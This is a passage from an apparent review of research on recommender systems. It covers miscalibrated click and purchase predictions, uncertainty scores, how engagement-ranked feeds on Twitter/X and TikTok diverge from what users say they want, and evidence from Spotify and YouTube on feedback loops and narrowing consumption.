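Filtering is one way a score that looks accurate overall can be wrong for particular cases. Another is using one estimate for different kinds of click. At Meta, as described earlier, a single estimate of the chance that a click would lead to a purchase was too low for people who tapped an ad's button and too high for people who only liked or commented on it. Shen and colleagues prove that no single estimate made before the click can be calibrated for both groups, because it can equal at most one of the two rates. Giving the model each user's history of click types, or adding specialised components to process that history,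 reduced the error within the two groups by at most 8%. Making a separate estimate for each kind of click removed more than 99% of the error. In a live experiment lasting several weeks, the system with separate estimates raised conversions per click by 2.8%.

Besides estimating separately how often each kind of click leads to a purchase, Meta's system has to predict which kind a particular person will make. Shen and colleagues calculated how much the forecasts would improve if that prediction were always right. In offline tests, before the platform's usual calibration step, the new system achieved only 2.4% of that possible improvement, or 4.1% with a click model five times as large. The system could therefore estimate the purchase rate for each kind of click accurately while still predicting poorly which kind an individual would make.

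Errors can also cancel across advertisers. Zhao and colleagues describe overestimates and underestimates as common in real recommenders. They used data from Huawei's advertising platform to test a model that predicts purchases and other conversions. Its overall ECE was 0.0022, which looks small partly because conversions are rare. But the predicted total for each advertiser was off by 37% on average, weighted by the amount of data. For example, the model might have predicted 137 or 63 conversions for an advertiser that had 100. Chance accounts for some of this gap, because many advertisers have few conversions.

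Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one smooth curve to all the scores, lowered the overall expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.0018 but raised the average error per advertiser to 39%. An engineer who monitored only the overall figure would have seen this as an improvement. Zhao and colleagues' method adjusts scores separately for different advertisers and apps, with smaller adjustments where there is less data. It reduced the average error per advertiser to 27%.

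### Unfamiliar interests and new items

A recommender has the least evidence about interests a user has never shown. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, measured the accuracy of click predictions in the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, which has tens of millions of daily users. They divided the predicted number of clicks by the actual number, so 1.0 is correct on average and anything higher is an overestimate. The ratio was 1.042 for categories a user had recently seen and 1.147 for those the user had not.

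Fan and colleagues think this happens because the model lacks evidence about the user and relies instead on how people who watch that category usually respond. Someone who has never chosen to watch fishing videos is probably less interested in them than the people who do. This explanation fits the numbers, but they did not test it separately.

Platforms often try to broaden people's feeds by raising the scores of unfamiliar items. For items raised this way, predicted clicks were 1.241 times actual clicks. Part of this excess comes from the adjustment itself, since multiplying a score that is already too high raises it further. In a live experiment, adding randomly chosen items from unfamiliar categories did not measurably increase the number of new categories users encountered and had no clear effect on total viewing.

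A better approach was to recycle unfamiliar items that the model had scored highly over the previous 30 days but never shown because other items took the available places. This increased the number of new categories discovered by 3.5% and completed views by 2.6%. Fan and colleagues argue that a high score is trustworthy here, because a model without enough information about a user could not produce one. People watched the recycled items about as often as the platform's average item. But the paper does not give the ratio of predicted to actual clicks for the recycled items, and overestimates tend to be concentrated among the highest scores. The experiment therefore shows that the scores helped to choose good items, which they could do even if they were too high.

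#### A system that predicted too few clicks

*GateSID* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2027), from an Alibaba team working on international shopping, reports that the existing production model underestimated click rates rather than overestimating them. The team grouped items by how long they had been on sale and how often users had seen them. The model's predictions were too low in every group, including the newest and least-seen items. A replacement model brought the ratio of predicted to actual clicks close to 1.0 in each group.

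The replacement model gives more weight to the title and images of new items, and more weight to past user behaviour for established ones, rather than correcting the scores afterwards. New items have very little behavioural evidence, and 46% of all items in the company's data had only one recorded interaction. In a one-month live test, the new model raised click rates by 1.1% and orders by 1.6%.

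This clearly contradicts the idea that production systems always overestimate interest, but it does not show that the baseline was suitably cautious. A system that predicts 4% when the true rate is 5% assigns too high a probability to the user ignoring the item. If it therefore stops showing the item, it will not collect the data needed to correct the error. The averages for each group could also hide opposite errors for different users. A model might underestimate interest in new items overall but overestimate their appeal to people who had never bought anything similar.

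### Corrections that go out of date

A calibration correction fitted to one period can be wrong for the next. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), a report on automating the development of industrial recommenders, describes a model that ranked items better than the existing one. Business reviewers then found that it predicted too many events online. An earlier correction had looked better calibrated in offline tests than it was in use, and a further one reduced the calibration error on test data by only about 23%.

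Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied calibration with 40 million ad views that the advertising company Avazu recorded over ten days in 2014. The data are old and the auctions were simulated, but the data are public, and Liu could follow the same models from day to day. Researchers often test a model on randomly chosen views from the same days it was trained on. Testing it on the first day after training is closer to how a company would use it. For the simplest model, the expected calibration error (ECE) on randomly chosen views was only 55% to 62% of the error on the first day after training.

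The errors changed direction over time rather than growing steadily. One neural network underestimated the click rate by 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points on the first two test days, then overestimated it by 0.2 and 0.5 points on the next two. Someone who measured it only once could have classified it as either underconfident or overconfident, depending on the day.

A common remedy is to recalibrate on the latest data. When Liu recalibrated on the previous six hours, the error increased in about a third of cases. For example, the neural network's predictions were too low in the six hours before its fourth test day, so a correction based on those hours would have raised predictions that were about to be too high. With twelve hours of data, 3 to 5 of the 36 corrections were harmful, depending on the training run, compared with 13 to 17 with six hours. With 24 hours, the number rose again. Recalibration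 had little financial effect, changing profits in the simulated auction by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

### Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A system with imperfect probabilities could still act cautiously if it had a way to identify its least reliable predictions. *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an uncertainty score to do this and tests it on data from an e-commerce advertising system. The score combines how far the model's prediction is from 50%, as a sign of how decisive it is, with how often the prediction's inputs, such as a particular user or item, appeared in the training data. Inputs that influenced the prediction more get more weight.

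Zhang and colleagues sorted the test cases into ten groups by uncertainty and found that the average squared error rose from each group to the next. The rank correlation between uncertainty and squared error was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order. The model's decisiveness alone gave 0.76. On two public advertising datasets, the combined score gave 0.88 and 0.86, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for decisiveness alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can be decisive about a rare combination because it has memorised a few noisy examples, and that counting the examples helps detect this.

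These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because even a perfectly calibrated model has larger squared errors on some predictions than on others. If it correctly predicts a 2% chance of a click, the expected squared error is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. If it correctly predicts a 20% chance, the expected squared error is 0.16. Only 2.5% of the cases in the e-commerce data had a positive outcome, and when there is no click, the squared error is the square of the prediction. Much of the correlation could therefore come from differences in predicted click rates.

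The model's ranking ability is better evidence that the uncertainty score identifies weak predictions. Its AUC was 0.824 among the least uncertain cases, 0.799 in the middle group and 0.762 among the most uncertain. In a seven-day live test, with daily updates to the counts, the correlation between uncertainty and error did not decline. The score therefore gave the system usable information about its own reliability, although the results do not establish that its click probabilities were calibrated. The system used the score to decide which difficult cases should get more computation, and a system could in principle use the same score to decide when to explore or ask.

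#### Uncertainty about a list

A recommender usually shows several items at once, so the reliability of the whole list matters too. In *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system's uncertainty predicts the quality of its lists. Their offline study used five recommenders and six public datasets covering products, films, books, jobs and local businesses. They counted a list as good if it placed the user's next recorded choice near the top.

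They estimated uncertainty about each item's score in three ways, one of which runs the model many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the score changes. From this they calculated how likely the system was to produce the same order again. If two items have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that the first really ranks higher is about 76%. If the second score were 1.9, the chance would fall to about 56%, even with the same uncertainty about each item. Combining such probabilities, with more weight on the top of the list, gives the uncertainty of the whole order.

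Lists the recommender was less certain about tended to be worse, but the relationship was weak. Averaged over all 30 combinations of recommender and dataset, the correlation between certainty and quality was 0.17 to 0.22, depending on the method of estimating uncertainty. Even a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in quality. When two lists clearly differed in uncertainty, the more certain one was better 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation varied widely across combinations. One recommender reached 0.76 on the job data, while another had almost no correlation on the local-business data.

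In a simulation, Li and colleagues found that the sum of the items' uncertainties had correlations of only 0.02 and 0.03 with accuracy, against 0.23 and 0.30 for certainty about the order. They also found no significant relationship between item-level uncertainty and quality in the real datasets. This contrasts with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who compared the error of single click predictions rather than the order of a list. A list can be in the right order even if every score in it is uncertain, provided that the scores are far enough apart.

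#### Users with little history

Li and colleagues also compared active users with inactive ones, who had fewer than five recorded interactions. Uncertainty predicted list quality less well for inactive users in three of the four datasets that had enough of them. The exception was book recommendations, where active readers had more varied interests. Uncertainty may therefore be least reliable at flagging poor recommendations for the users a system has the least data on, although the comparison used only one of the five recommenders.

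On Taobao, recycling high-scoring items increased the share of unfamiliar categories in the feeds of the most active users by 8.9 percentage points. It left the share essentially unchanged for the least active users, because the system had scored too few items for them to have a useful supply to recycle. Neither study measured calibration for new users separately, so it remains unclear whether systems are more overconfident about them or just less accurate.

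### What the measured outcomes leave out

All of these comparisons depend on an outcome the company can record, such as a relevance label, a click or a purchase. Suppose someone short of money searches for a quick loan. A system might correctly give an advertisement a 95% chance of being relevant and a 10% chance of being clicked, but the person might later wish they had never seen it. Further calibration of these probabilities would not reveal that regret.

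Microsoft's experiment provides some evidence that its relevance labels reflect something users care about. Removing ads with inflated scores raised the click rate on the remaining ads and lowered the rate of quick returns to the search results. But the changes were small, and both measures record behaviour, so they can't show whether people were glad to find an ad or were just tempted into clicking it. To learn that, a company would have to ask people or find other evidence of what they endorse.

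## Comparing what feeds select with what users say they want

Some platforms ask users what they want, and so do outside researchers, who can't see a feed's forecasts but can collect the posts it selects and have users rate them. On Twitter, now X, the ranking algorithm gets people to read and react much more than a plain list of recent posts does. Yet users rate the posts it selects only slightly higher than the posts in that list, and they rate its political selections lower. These ratings help evaluate the platform's decision to treat likely engagement as a reason to show someone a post, not the accuracy of its engagement forecasts.

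### Twitter's choices and its users' ratings

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and compared two versions of each person's feed. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm had chosen, covering the page so that the user could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The user then read both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" each one when using Twitter. A yes counted as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1.

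Recent posts from followed accounts are a useful comparison for the algorithmic feed because users choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will find angry posts in both, so a difference between the two reflects the algorithm's selection and not just the user's taste in accounts.

Users rated the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones overall, but 0.18 standard deviations lower among political posts. If the ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a random post from the algorithm higher than a random recent post about 52% of the time overall and about 45% among political posts.

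The algorithm has a much larger effect on behaviour. Twitter's own randomised tests found that it increased time spent on the platform. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). The algorithm can also choose its ten posts from a large pool, while the chronological list shows only the ten most recent. If likely engagement were a good guide to what people want to see, users should have preferred the algorithm's choices by a wide margin.

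The content of the posts may explain why they did not. The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users also said the selected posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. But the posts made users happier as well as angrier, so the algorithm was not selecting only unpleasant material.

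The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Milli and colleagues looked at each feed at a single moment and asked people to judge every post, whereas users can normally skip posts they dislike. Judging every post could make an algorithm that picks a few excellent posts and several bad ones look worse than it feels in use.

#### A feed ranked by the answers

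Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. From the twenty or so posts each person had rated, they took the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. These posts were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter selected.

However, the new ranking was less partisan almost entirely because it removed posts from the other side. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, but the share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the new ranking and Twitter's.

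Half of the twenty posts came from the engagement algorithm, which may have left few civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. A platform could choose from far more posts and might find some. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. A score with only three values produces many ties, so the tie-breaking rule has plenty of influence. But the rule reflects the researchers' view of a good feed, and nobody had asked the users whether they shared it.

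### Later studies of X

Rating posts one at a time might miss the value of a feed as a whole, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, asked people about their experience after a week on each feed. They followed 243 X users in late 2023. In the first week, the users browsed as usual. In the second, software restricted each of them to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline, chosen at random, and in the third it switched them to the other.

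Users loaded about 709 more posts in a week with X's algorithmic timeline than with the chronological one, and liked, reposted or commented about 20 more times. Their average satisfaction with X was 3.21 on a five-point scale with the algorithmic timeline and 3.23 with the chronological one, which is not a significant difference.

Users were most satisfied (3.38) in the week when they could use X freely. During that week, 43% saw posts from both timelines. People may want different feeds at different times, in which case no single ranking would suit them. But the unrestricted week always came first, so satisfaction may also have been lower afterward because users grew tired of the study or disliked losing the choice.

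Wang and colleagues found that the news sources in the algorithmic timeline were less extreme and less in line with the user's politics. This seems to contradict the earlier audit, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues scored the outlets that posts linked to, and fewer than 1% of posts in the algorithmic timeline had a news link, so an angry post about the other party usually wouldn't be scored. The algorithm may also have changed in the months between the studies.

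A larger experiment found a similar gap between use and benefit. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted some political opinions, but did not significantly change well-being.

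This last result is weak evidence that the algorithm made no difference to people's lives. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, which is too few to detect a small effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over periods of up to six months.

#### Why engagement might point the wrong way

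The study of 715 X users mentioned earlier found that the algorithm favoured posts at odds with people's values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how people ranked 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts, as labelled by a language model. The values common among the accounts a person followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with that person's own, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those accounts' posts had a slightly negative correlation, −0.15. This suggests that the mismatch came from how the algorithm selected posts rather than from which accounts people followed.

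Different kinds of engagement fitted people's values to different degrees:

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply because they want to argue. Twitter's 2023 ranking weights strongly favoured replies, so forecasting replies more accurately would show users more posts that provoke them, and a system that forecast replies perfectly could fill a feed with such posts.

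The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies whose values they could label, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which implies about 65 replies. They did not test experimentally whether replies cause the mismatch. A second study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a slight match for Republicans (0.04). X later cut the weight it gives replies, so researchers could test whether the mismatch shrinks.

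### Ranking by survey answers

Platforms have known about the gap for years. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the platform allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Cunningham and colleagues, who summarise a workshop with experts from seven major platforms, report that five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings. A typical question is whether a post was worth the user's time.

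Surveys of a random sample represent users more evenly than clicks do, because a small group of very active users produces much of the engagement on most platforms. But a platform can survey only a small fraction of viewings, so it trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say. These predictions are often poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

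A model can be weak without being overconfident. Suppose half of all viewers say a video was worth their time. If a model's predictions are calibrated and have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, their standard deviation must be 0.2 × 50 = 10 percentage points, so most predictions would fall between 40% and 60%. A model with the same correlation that often predicted 10% or 90% would be badly overconfident. The workshop summary does not include the spread of the predictions, so the platform's model could have been calibrated or overconfident.

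Meta tested survey-based ranking on more than 10 million users. It raised or lowered Facebook videos' positions using the model described earlier, which estimates whether a video matches a viewer's interests. High survey ratings increased by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in engagement suggests that a platform can respond to what users say without losing their attention. The higher ratings are less surprising, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of question.

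#### Which question to ask

Whether the answers are useful to the company can depend on which question it asks. *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), compared three questions shown after videos in 18 countries. The questions were whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers.

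Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using past behaviour and other information about the user and video predicted this correctly 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised accuracy to 83.0%, but neither of the other answers made a significant difference. The answers about returning shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement, so the platform could not have worked them out from those signals.

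This shows that a survey can improve a forecast of behaviour, not that it measures what users want. Someone who wishes she could stop watching gambling videos may truthfully answer that she is very likely to come back. Asking whether a video was worth her time comes closer to measuring what she endorses, but that question did not help predict whether users returned. A company that chose survey questions by how well they predict return could end up with another measure of engagement.

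Bakhshi and colleagues built some caution into their system. It raises a video's score only if the model predicts a more than 76% chance that the user would say they were likely to return, a threshold chosen so that 80% of such predictions are right. It lowers the score if the chance is below 38%, where 60% of the negative predictions are right, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

But the researchers trained the model without the people who answered "neither likely nor unlikely", because including them made it worse at telling the other two groups apart. Suppose 60 of 100 viewers say they are likely to return, 15 say they are unlikely to, and 25 choose the middle answer. A model trained on the remaining 75 would estimate the average chance of a positive answer at 80%, when it is 60% among all 100. Unless the company corrected for this, the model's probabilities would be too high for viewers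 in general.

In a two-week live test, the new ranking reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%, but visits per user rose by only 0.03%. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that platforms seldom manage to change overall satisfaction. When Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Surveys can help remove posts people dislike, but there is little evidence that they make people much happier with a platform.

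### When users correct a feed

Users can also state preferences outside surveys, by pressing buttons such as "Not Interested". But at most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a feed matches what a user wants.

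In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how much a correction changes TikTok's feed. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones and trained each one to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 videos, then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts to try different corrections from the same starting point.

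In a preliminary trial on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" on each one. That last share was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no history. The button therefore worked well, with only about ten presses per account. But TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

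Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts began watching it again while matching accounts kept rejecting it. The researchers called it a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after training | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
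| Share for an untrained account | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs where the button beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Using the button kept the topic away for longer than skipping did, but the topic still came back in a third of the runs. Bringing it back may be right if the user has changed her mind, but it is wrong if she is trying to give up gambling and has had a bad evening. The viewing record looks the same in both cases, and a feed that shows her betting videos again is in effect giving her latest behaviour more weight than her earlier request. It could instead ask whether she still wants to avoid the topic.

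These accounts were more consistent than people are. They rejected every video on the topic that the researchers' software recognised, and had no other interests to replace it. Kaplan and colleagues stress that real users may see different results, and that a statistically clear reduction can still fall short of what someone expects from a button marked "Not Interested". A person who wanted no betting videos could reasonably feel ignored if she still saw a few each day.

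#### Describing a whole feed

Buttons apply to one post at a time, and some researchers have tried to give users broader control. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds as they browse, using 78 values such as wisdom and usefulness. Language models rate how strongly each post expresses each value.

People may still find it hard to turn what they want into settings. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants were interviewed about their ideal feed, while others filled in structured settings by hand. Interviewed participants preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Among those who used the settings, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The interview seems to have drawn out something that the settings missed. Even so, about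 half the time it didn't produce a feed that participants preferred to the baseline, so a system shouldn't treat even a detailed statement of someone's wishes as certain.

### Whether to believe the answers

Developers sometimes treat survey answers as users' true preferences and clicks as an approximation of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, assumes that questionnaire answers directly reflect "the user's true satisfaction". Economists, by contrast, have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people give up nothing by stating a preference. On that view, the Twitter audit may have found a fault in the survey rather than in the feed.

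There are good reasons to doubt users' survey answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger people in general. Several platforms found it hard to get any answer below 4 on a five-point scale. Companies can also choose a question because of the answers it will produce. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

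Choices in a settings menu can be equally unreliable evidence of what users want. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the feature on. When the company hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. An estimate of users' preferences based on this setting would therefore depend heavily on the default.

Fatigue, one of these problems, cannot by itself explain why the algorithm's political posts scored lower on Twitter. People who rate twenty posts in a row may get tired and answer carelessly, and some fatigue probably remained after Milli and colleagues excluded those who failed attention checks. But because the posts appeared in random order, careless answers would affect both lists about equally and push their average ratings together, making a real difference look smaller.

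People who enjoy political fights might be embarrassed to admit it, and describe the calmer reader they would like to be. This bias probably accounts for some of the gap between what feeds select and what users say they want. But users also kept the attacks on their opponents and asked for fewer posts from the other side, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to look fair. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, users' stated values also matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted. Reposts are public, so people may choose them partly for show as well, but the match does mean that some actions agree with what people say, and a feed's designers have to decide which actions to count.

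The preference for one's own side is a reason to question whether a platform should give people everything they ask for. It does not show that their answers are inaccurate, because someone can sincerely want a one-sided feed. The effect is also not universal. Milli and colleagues cite work on Facebook in which engagement-based ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did, the reverse of what they found for politics.

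Few researchers propose replacing clicks with stated preferences, and nobody has shown that feeds should do so. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study in which young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people, recommends ranking by stated preference alongside engagement.

Even when behaviour is the only evidence considered, users' early response to a change can be a poor guide to what they do later. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months.

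## Field evidence on feedback loops and changing tastes

Recommenders change what people watch and listen to, and experiments can detect this within days. Evidence that they narrow people's consumption is mixed, and there is little evidence that they change what people want. Most experiments have lasted only weeks, and those that looked for deeper changes usually measured political opinions rather than tastes. The clearest sign that a feedback loop had made a system's estimates of people's preferences wrong comes from experiments with exploration, in which the system showed videos it would otherwise have passed over and many of them found large audiences.

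### A simulated loop with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. Each user multiplied an item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n was its position, and chose the item with the highest result. A user would therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if its known value was more than about 6.3 times as high.

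Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew everyone's true preferences. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 33%.

When the recommenders were trained on the data only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, they learned from choices that their own earlier recommendations had influenced. Users' choices then became more alike than under ideal recommendations, and the difference grew with each cycle without a matching gain in value. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to someone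 else's.

The simulation held tastes fixed, so only behaviour changed. Real logs could show the same growing uniformity even if nobody's tastes changed, so field studies have to distinguish three effects. A recommender narrows exposure if it shows a smaller range of items. It changes behaviour if people click on, play or buy different things as a result. It changes preferences if people come to want different things from the same options. Someone whose home page fills with jazz has narrower exposure, and if she plays more jazz, her behaviour has changed. To find out whether she now likes jazz more, researchers would have to ask her and a comparison group, or offer them all the same wide selection.

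### Variety in listening

In spring 2019, Spotify tested how personalisation affects variety. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report the results in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, the app's home page offered each user ten podcasts. One group saw podcasts picked by a neural network based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

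The personalised group played 28.9% more podcasts. Among people who played at least one, the variety of each person's listening was 11.5% lower, while variety across the group as a whole was 6.0% higher. Holtz and colleagues measured individual variety by Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ s_c × ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of a person's listening in category c. Someone who plays only true crime has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between true crime and comedy has an entropy of 0.69.

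The 11.5% fall could have happened without anyone's listening becoming narrower. Holtz and colleagues estimate that the extra plays came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast and who played about 1.5 each. A person who plays a single podcast with one category label has an entropy of 0, so adding many such people lowers the average even if nobody else changes. Holtz and colleagues accept that this comparison is not causal, because it leaves out everyone who played nothing.

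The experiment compared personalised recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, and recommending by popularity had produced the most uniform behaviour in the simulation. The rise in variety across the group therefore need not contradict the simulation's finding that recommenders made people more alike. Personalised recommendations made people less alike than popularity lists did, but the experiment didn't measure how varied their listening would have been without any recommendations.

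Other field experiments have produced mixed results on whether recommenders increase or reduce variety. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which a recommender left each person's variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across the group. In their example, four people who each consumed a different item all switch to the same two items, so each person's variety rises from one item to two while the group's falls from four to two.

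#### Longer records

Logs cover longer periods than experiments but make causes harder to identify. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used Spotify's records to compare music that people found on their own with music that algorithms recommended. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, listening was more varied when people chose for themselves, and those whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from recommendations. Recommendations may narrow listening, but the same pattern could appear if people searched for music when they felt adventurous and played recommendations when they wanted something familiar.

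*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) instead examines how people's listening changed when they started using Spotify. They listened to more music, which by itself makes any two people more likely to overlap. If two people each play 100 songs at random from a catalogue of 1,000, they will share about 5% of the songs that either plays. If they play 200 each, they will share about 11%. After adjusting for this, the study found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less alike, especially among heavy users, and that the effect grew over time. The comparison measures the effect of the whole service, including its huge catalogue, so the recommender may not be the cause.

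The result can also depend on how researchers divide time. Someone who plays only jazz in January and only metal in February has a varied record over the two months but a narrow one in each. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops, argues that researchers need to measure diversity both at the end of a period and as it changes along the way. It treats the long-term loss of diversity, for individuals and for whole groups of users, as an unsolved design problem.

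### Separating YouTube's choices from its viewers'

Studies that followed YouTube viewers for many months found that, on average, they did not watch more radical content over time, although critics have accused the site's recommender of leading people towards extreme videos. But researchers can't tell from viewing logs what people would have watched without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to estimate the recommender's effect.

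The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 93 came from the group that watched the most far-right news. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

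The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. In their regression, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation, 0.016 for random sidebar picks and 0.047 for the homepage, or between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 to 0.003, so thirty such videos would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. For people who watched mostly centrist news, the recommendations made little difference.

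People who had just watched several far-right videos close together went on to watch more of them. Accounts with the same viewing history did not go on to watch as many, so the recommender did not cause the increase. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a burst signals a change in the viewer's preferences.

The experiment gives good evidence about what the recommender did next, but much less about where the viewers' tastes came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define "preference" as the gap between the real person's viewing and the recommendation-following account's. But the real people had probably used YouTube for years. If recommendations helped give someone a taste for far-right videos in 2018, the researchers would count that taste as the person's own. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by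 50% to 70%. The moderate recommendations may therefore result more from a policy on what to promote than from a cautious estimate of what each viewer wanted.

#### How quickly the system updates

A second experiment tested whether the recommender keeps relying on an old estimate after a viewer's behaviour changes. Accounts copied the histories of 44 far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly centrist news. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist viewer's, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and it changed more slowly after the longer history.

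YouTube's sidebar therefore adapted quickly, at least when the change in interests was abrupt and complete. Real people's interests usually shift more gradually, with lapses, and in the TikTok tests described earlier, a rejected topic could return once an account started watching it again. A system that needs only 30 videos to drop an old interest may also be just as quick to treat a passing interest as a lasting one.

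### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

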